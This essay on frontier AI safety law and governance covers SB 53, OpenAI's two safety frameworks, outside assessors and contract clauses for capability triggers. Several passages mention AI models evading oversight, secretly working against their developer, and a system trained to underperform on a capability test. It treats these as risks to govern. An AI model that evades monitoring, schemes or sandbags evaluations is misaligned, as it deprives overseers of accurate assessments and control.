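| California's SB 53 | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, on similar tests | Publish a framework and follow it; report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | In force from 1 January 2027 |
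| The EU's AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs agrees to write a safety and security framework with defined risk levels and to send it to the EU's AI Office. Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement, so that a developer would not be the only judge of its compliance. OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress write the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank.

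Under SB 53, a framework comes closer to being a legal trigger, because the state attorney general can seek penalties for violating it. Members of the public cannot, just as they cannot enforce OpenAI's other commitments. Developers also set their own thresholds. They can choose a high threshold or a vague safeguard, as long as they publish a framework that covers the required topics. They can weaken the framework later if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

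As a side effect, the law gives companies a reason to make their promises less specific. A developer can be fined for breaking a precise and demanding promise, but it is much harder to prove that it broke a promise to take "appropriate" measures. Leaving the thresholds to developers may still have been sensible, since California's legislators had little basis in 2025 for writing technical thresholds into a statute.

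The fines are small for companies of this size. At the annual revenue rate of $50 billion that OpenAI reported in September 2026, it would take in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes, and the maximum European fine would be about $1.5 billion. A finding that a company had broken its safety promises could also hurt it in other ways, for example with business customers or with investors before a stock-market listing.

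### Did releasing GPT-5.3-Codex break the law?

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity, its first model at that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing it without safeguards that its own framework required.

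The dispute was about safeguards against misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The table in the Preparedness Framework describes risks in one column and lists safeguards in another. For a model with High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use, with no further condition. According to the risk column, such a model could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

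In a Fortune report that month, OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It admitted that its framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. The California Attorney General's Office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. The office does not appear to have brought a case over the release.

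The watchdog's reading of the table is better, because the table states the requirement without the condition. OpenAI's reading is still arguable, since the only explanation in the table for the safeguard involves autonomy. A court would probably look at the whole document and might find both readings reasonable, as the Delaware court did with one of the Syntimmune criteria. The Delaware court could turn to the parties' negotiations, but OpenAI negotiated its framework with nobody, so the best evidence of what OpenAI meant would be its own internal messages.

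OpenAI was also responsible for judging autonomy. Long-range autonomy is only a "research category" in its framework, which means OpenAI had not yet developed a mature way to measure it. If the company's reading is correct, a legal duty depended on a capability for which OpenAI had set no threshold.

### OpenAI's second framework

On 28 May 2026, less than four months after the allegation, OpenAI published a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company identifies it as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as its own policy.

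Not For Private Gain called the new framework a "watered-down version" of the old one and argued that OpenAI faces penalties only for breaking the new one. The table compares the two frameworks.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cyber threshold | Critical | Tier 3, with almost the same definition |
| What follows from it | OpenAI halts development until it has specified safeguards | OpenAI does not release the model unless it reduces the risk to an acceptable level |
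| Models covered | Includes models in development and important internal systems | Mainly released models; internal ones in some cases, for the risk that they evade oversight |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will use it if it decides that a release warrants this and testing is available | OpenAI "may" seek it |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
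| Manipulation of the public | Excluded since 2025 | Included, although OpenAI has not finished the risk levels |

As critics point out, the most important difference is that the document SB 53 enforces omits the requirement to halt development, which made Critical a strong trigger. If OpenAI had kept training Astra in August 2026 with no new safeguards, it would have broken the Preparedness Framework but perhaps not the one SB 53 enforces.

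Their description of the new framework as narrower is only partly fair, because the framework also covers much smaller disasters and an extra category of risk. The difference in outside testing is also smaller than they suggest, since OpenAI left itself a lot of discretion in the older document too. Both changes in scope closely follow SB 53, which contains the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion and addresses internal models that evade oversight.

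OpenAI (2026) gave a different account when it published the new framework, saying that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The new framework applies the relevant parts to OpenAI's legal duties. In the new document, OpenAI adds that the Preparedness Framework defines catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal computing thresholds.

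This explanation is reasonable, and Anthropic had done much the same in December 2025, when it published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. That is probably why it could drop its pledge to pause two months later without raising a question under the California law. A company that wants to experiment with ambitious safety rules has some reason to keep them where a mistake will not bring a fine. But this leaves both companies' strictest promises outside the documents that the state can enforce directly.

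OpenAI's legal department also has a larger role in the new framework. It oversees the process for changing the framework and decides which updates it needs. The company presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which may not mean that the committee has to approve them.

A prosecutor might still try to rely on the older framework. OpenAI wrote that the two documents "together describe" its practices, and the newer one refers readers to an appendix of the older one for details of how OpenAI decides on releases. The prosecutor would struggle to establish a duty to halt development from these references, because OpenAI named only the newer document as its framework under the law.

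### Enforcement through consumer law

A promise outside the legal framework can also have legal consequences if the company misleads people about it. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. California's older Unfair Competition Law prohibits fraudulent and unlawful business practices by companies of every kind.

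Bonta's November lawsuit relies on the older law. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he challenges. CBS News does not list a breach of SB 53 among the grounds it reports.

One possible reason for that choice is that the agents in the attack were running on experimental models during a test, while OpenAI's legal framework covers mainly models it has released. The exception for models that evade oversight might have applied, but the state would have had to prove that OpenAI broke a specific part of a loosely worded document. As with the memorandum, deception may be easier to prove. The Unfair Competition Law also lets the state treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice,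 so SB 53 could still become relevant to the case.

If Bonta wins on this theory, a voluntary framework would carry some legal risk. OpenAI could still change its thresholds, but it could not claim to be following them when it was not. This would protect the public from false reassurance, but it would not stop a company from openly announcing a weaker policy, as Anthropic did in February.

### Outside assessors and shared thresholds

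OpenAI has begun to let outsiders check some of its judgements. In November 2026 it signed agreements with the AI research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four will get access to unreleased models, training data, source code and staff, as their work requires. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice.

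This is an improvement on a company assessing its own models, and it fulfils a promise that OpenAI made in the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. But OpenAI has announced only that the assessors will evaluate and report. It has not given them the power to decide that a model has reached a threshold or to stop its release.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed shared standards that would include capability thresholds and would address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability level. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

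OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity takes little computation and gives a single number, so it avoids many of the arguments over words such as "autonomous". According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and that they miss the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores because they come from its internal code. A developer could therefore pass a threshold in practice while its perplexity score indicated that it had not.

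The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds and what role governments would have. Unless these questions are settled, a shared threshold would have the same weakness as the pledge that Anthropic dropped, because developers could abandon it as soon as they suspected that another had.

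## How could a capability trigger be written so that it holds?

A contract is harder to change than a safety framework, but OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI clause less than seven years after they first signed it. A lasting trigger has to work in circumstances its authors could not foresee, and it has to stay in force even when everyone who signed it wants to remove it.

Lawyers have few examples to copy. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) reports that terms specific to AI were rare in a search of more than 670 publicly filed technology agreements signed since the start of 2023.

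### Who decides when the contract is silent?

No contract covers everything that could happen. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the economist Oliver Hart (2017) recalls realising with Sanford Grossman in 1983 that the important question is who has the right to decide matters a contract leaves out. They called this right the residual control right, and concluded that owning an asset means holding it over that asset.

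In Hart's example, a power plant builds next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but nobody can list every possible impurity in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the problem. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig and more expensive to burn, and the contract may allow it. The plant has no good alternative supplier, so the mine can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, which economists call hold-up.

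"AGI" in the 2019 contract was a lot like "pure". The companies had a rough idea of what it meant, and OpenAI's board had the right to decide the rest, while Microsoft was building data centres for a partner it could not easily replace. Hart's theory predicts that a company in this position will invest less or ask for more control. Microsoft kept investing, but it got an expert panel in 2025 and a fixed end date in 2026.

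In *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, Cullen O'Keefe gives three reasons why people leave gaps in agreements: negotiating is expensive, they underestimate how badly things can go, and they can't be sure how a court will read their words. Advanced AI makes this worse because the parties may not know the possible outcomes, which O'Keefe compares to rolling a die without knowing how many sides it has. He concludes that the parties should agree in advance to accept some decisions made later, with better information, and set standards to limit those decisions.

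### Why parties renegotiate just before a trigger fires

A vague trigger gives both companies a reason to settle, because they expect a long fight over whether it has fired. Suppose that a declaration of AGI would move $30 billion from a partner to a developer, and that the fight would cost each of them $500 million. The $30 billion would only move between them, but settling before the fight would save them $1 billion in total.

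The parties have much more reason to drop a trigger that protects outsiders. If a contract required the developer to hand AGI to a charity, and each company would lose $30 billion in profit as a result, they would gain $60 billion between them by dropping the trigger. The public might lose far more, but it would have no part in the negotiation. Hart's early models assume that renegotiation is efficient once both sides can see what the contract left out, but this means efficient only for those two sides.

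Timing matters too. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes two great powers that each have a 50% chance of dominating the other. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each side values resources by order of magnitude, the gamble is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer a deal that gives them 5,000 each. Once one side's chance of winning rises above roughly 92%, it would rather gamble than split evenly.

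Forethought mainly discusses states, which have no court above them, though the same reasoning could apply to companies. A court can hold a company to a bargain it made early, unless the other party releases it.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a trigger that avoids defining AGI. An AI company would sign a contract to donate part of its profits if they became enormous. A separate body, the distributor, would spend the money for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI was among the report's funders.

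A shorter paper, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), defined a windfall as profits that a company could not earn without "fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI capabilities". The full report measures a windfall by comparing a company's annual profits with gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. The rates below are only illustrative.

| Annual profits as a share of GWP | Share of the profits in this bracket that the company donates |
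|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when GWP is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, or just under 10% of its profits.

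The payment grows gradually, so no single threshold is worth fighting over. If the company and the distributor disagreed in 2060 about whether profits were 0.99% or 1.01% of GWP, the payment would differ by about $5.6 billion, on profits of $2.7 trillion. Under the AGI clause, one decision could have shifted several times that amount.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors can lawfully sign a windfall clause because its expected cost is low. At a 10% discount rate, a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards costs about $649 million in today's money, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The expected cost rises with the chance of a windfall, so a company that expects one has the least reason to sign.

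They also considered how a company might evade the clause. Moving profits to a subsidiary would not work if the contract counted the whole group's profits, and paying the money out as dividends would be illegal if it left the company unable to meet its obligations. If the company sold its AI to a buyer that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit. The last answer is the weakest because the clause would not cover any later increase in the technology's value.

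The proposal has two larger limits. First, investors might prefer competitors that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern and suggest donating non-voting shares instead of cash, so that a company could still offer new investors a prior claim on its profits. Second, the clause shares out profits without affecting who controls the technology. A developer that used AGI only inside its own laboratory might owe nothing for years.

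### Special shares and statutes

A company can also try to protect its mission through special classes of shares or a board appointed by outsiders. Hart and the economist Luigi Zingales recommended such devices against what they call amoral drift, the tendency of listed companies to abandon social commitments under market pressure. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that at AI companies these devices guard against the wrong people, because the greater threat comes from "superstakeholders", such as employees and technology suppliers with a large stake in future profits. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's board reversed its dismissal of Sam Altman after employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

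In Hart's theory, buying a coal mine gives the buyer little power if nobody else can do the manager's job. Similarly, a trigger that hands board seats to a trust gives the trust little power if the staff can leave together. The chapter predicted that both OpenAI and Anthropic would drift towards profit. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause fits that prediction, although the company cited competition from other developers, not pressure from its staff.

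A legislature could write a trigger into law, for example as a tax on windfall profits. Companies could not amend the law by agreement among themselves, and it would cover those that refused to sign an agreement. O'Keefe and colleagues support such taxes but doubt that a global one is politically feasible, and a national tax would mostly benefit the country where the company is based. They suggest that a well-designed global tax should replace the Windfall Clause, with an independent body judging whether the tax is good enough to do so.

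### Dates, money or capability?

Triggers based on dates or money are the easiest to apply. Hart cites a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of venture capital contracts, which often tie control to measures such as earnings or net worth. Investors may take over the board if earnings fall below a set level, and founders gain control if the company does well. An AI company's mission trigger would work the other way, since outsiders would need more control if the technology succeeded spectacularly.

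Fixed dates also let companies plan, but they may not match when the capability arrives. Forecasts of advanced AI range from 2028 to 2050 or later, depending partly on the definition, so a 2035 date could be seven years late or fifteen years early. If it were late, terms written for ordinary software would govern AGI in the meantime. A money cap has a similar problem, because a developer could build a dangerous system and never sell it.

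A mixed trigger takes effect at whichever of several events comes first, such as the date or fundraising total in Anthropic's trust. Including a date among the events limits what anyone can gain by stalling. In the earlier illustration, a declaration at the start of 2028 would have saved OpenAI $30 billion. If the payments end in 2030 anyway, a declaration at the start of that year saves $10 billion, so the threat of making one is worth a third as much, before legal costs.

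This form suits consequences that the parties could accept even without AGI, such as the end of an exclusive licence, but not an investor's obligation to pay $35 billion.

### A model clause, improved in stages

Consider a developer that licenses its models to a commercial partner and pays it a share of revenue. The simplest trigger resembles OpenAI's original one:

> When the Developer's board decides that the Developer has built AGI, the Partner's licence will not cover the AGI system, and the Developer will owe the Partner no share of the revenue from it.

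The most obvious improvement is to replace "AGI" with an event that someone can measure.

> A "Qualifying System" is an AI model, with the software it normally runs with, that does at least 55% of 500 test tasks as well as the median experienced worker. It may ask for human help no more than once in eight hours of work. The tasks are a random sample of paid work that people can do entirely on a computer. A task's chance of selection is proportional to the wages paid for it in 2026.

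This settles several questions that the OpenAI Charter leaves open, including which work counts, at what prices and compared with whom. A drafter could answer them differently, for example by including physical work.

The pass mark is 55% rather than 50% because a random sample can misrepresent how much of the work a system can do. A system that could do half the work would pass a 50% mark about half the time, but a 55% mark only about 1.4% of the time. A system that could do 60% of the work would pass the 55% mark about 99% of the time. The number of attempts also matters, because a system with a 1.4% chance of passing once has a 13% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

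The next addition names the evaluator. It also introduces the Guardian, a charity that represents the public.

> A panel of three decides whether a system qualifies. The Developer, the Partner and the Guardian appoint one member each. No member may hold shares in either company. Any of the three may request a test, but the panel will test no more than once every six months. The Developer must give the panel access to its unreleased systems. The panel's findings and its reading of this clause are final.

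Unlike OpenAI under the October 2025 terms, the developer here cannot avoid the question by staying silent.

A deadline and a default come next, along with a fixed date.

> The panel must report within 90 days of a request, and the Partner may not use the system until it does. If the panel misses the deadline, the Partner loses the system, but the Developer still owes every payment it would have owed if the system had not qualified. The Partner's licence covers no system completed after 31 December 2035, whether or not it qualifies.

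The default outcome is unpleasant for both companies, so neither should want to stall the panel. If the payments were $10 billion a year, the developer would pay about $2.5 billion during a 90-day review and would have to keep paying if the deadline passed without a decision.

The remaining stages limit amendment and let an outsider enforce the clause.

> The companies may change this clause only with the Guardian's written consent, 90 days after publishing the proposed change, and not while a test is under way.

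> The Guardian is a party to this contract and may ask a court to order either company to comply. The Developer pays the Guardian's legal costs. The Developer may release a Qualifying System only with the Guardian's consent. No director of the Guardian may work for either company, sit on its board or hold its shares.

The Guardian has to sign because two companies can usually cancel a ban on amendments as easily as any other term. The Guardian should also promise something in return, such as organising the tests, because exchanging promises creates an ordinary binding contract. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend the rule on legal costs, and also suggest that the charity have access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in court.

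### Testing the clause

**A disputed benchmark result.** The developer's system passes 281 of the 500 tasks, or 56.2%. The partner objects that the developer wrote special software for the test and that some of the tasks were flawed. If the panel threw out 14 tasks that the system had passed, the score would drop to 54.9%, below the pass mark. Under this wording, the parties can still argue over a score near the pass mark, but the panel must settle the dispute by a set deadline, and a court would have only limited grounds to intervene.

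**A merger.** If another technology company bought the developer through a reverse triangular merger, the contract would normally survive. But the buyer could move the researchers to its own laboratory and build the system there, and the clause covers only the developer. The contract needs another sentence:

> "The Developer" includes every company in its group and anyone who acquires its models or code. The Developer may not complete a merger or sale until the buyer has signed this contract.

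The Guardian would need a court order to enforce this, because a judge would struggle to say how much money the public had lost if, for example, the developer sold a research unit with a 30% chance of building a Qualifying System. If the partner bought the developer, only the Guardian would have any reason to enforce the clause, because the two companies would have the same owner.

**Both companies may want to drop the clause.** They would need the Guardian's consent, but they could offer it money. If the Guardian has a broad charitable purpose, its directors might reasonably accept a $5 billion endowment, which could pay for a lot of good work. A narrower purpose would make accepting harder to justify and give an attorney general clearer grounds to object. The companies could also cancel the whole contract and sign a new one without the trigger, so the clause should state that it survives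 the end of the contract.

### What better wording cannot fix

Any test only approximates what the drafters care about. The most dangerous system might be brilliant at AI research but could still fail the model clause's test, because AI research is a small part of all paid work. The panel could have the power to update the tasks, but then the result would depend more on its judgement, and the companies would have more to gain by influencing the panel.

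The Guardian can only request tests of systems it knows about. A developer could hide a system, or train it to do badly on the test, and the people most likely to notice would be employees who own its shares. The panel also faces conflicts of interest, because many of the experts who understand these systems have worked for the companies that build them or hope to.

Courts may also be too slow or too weak. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a company with windfall profits would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and might defeat legal challenges or even bribe or threaten officials. A developer that had built AGI might have similar power before it earned any profit.

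A contract binds only those who sign it. If careful developers accept a strict trigger and others do not, investment may move to the others, and the first company to build AGI may be one that never agreed to a trigger. A statute could cover every company in one country, but the companies would keep lobbying the legislature, which could repeal it.
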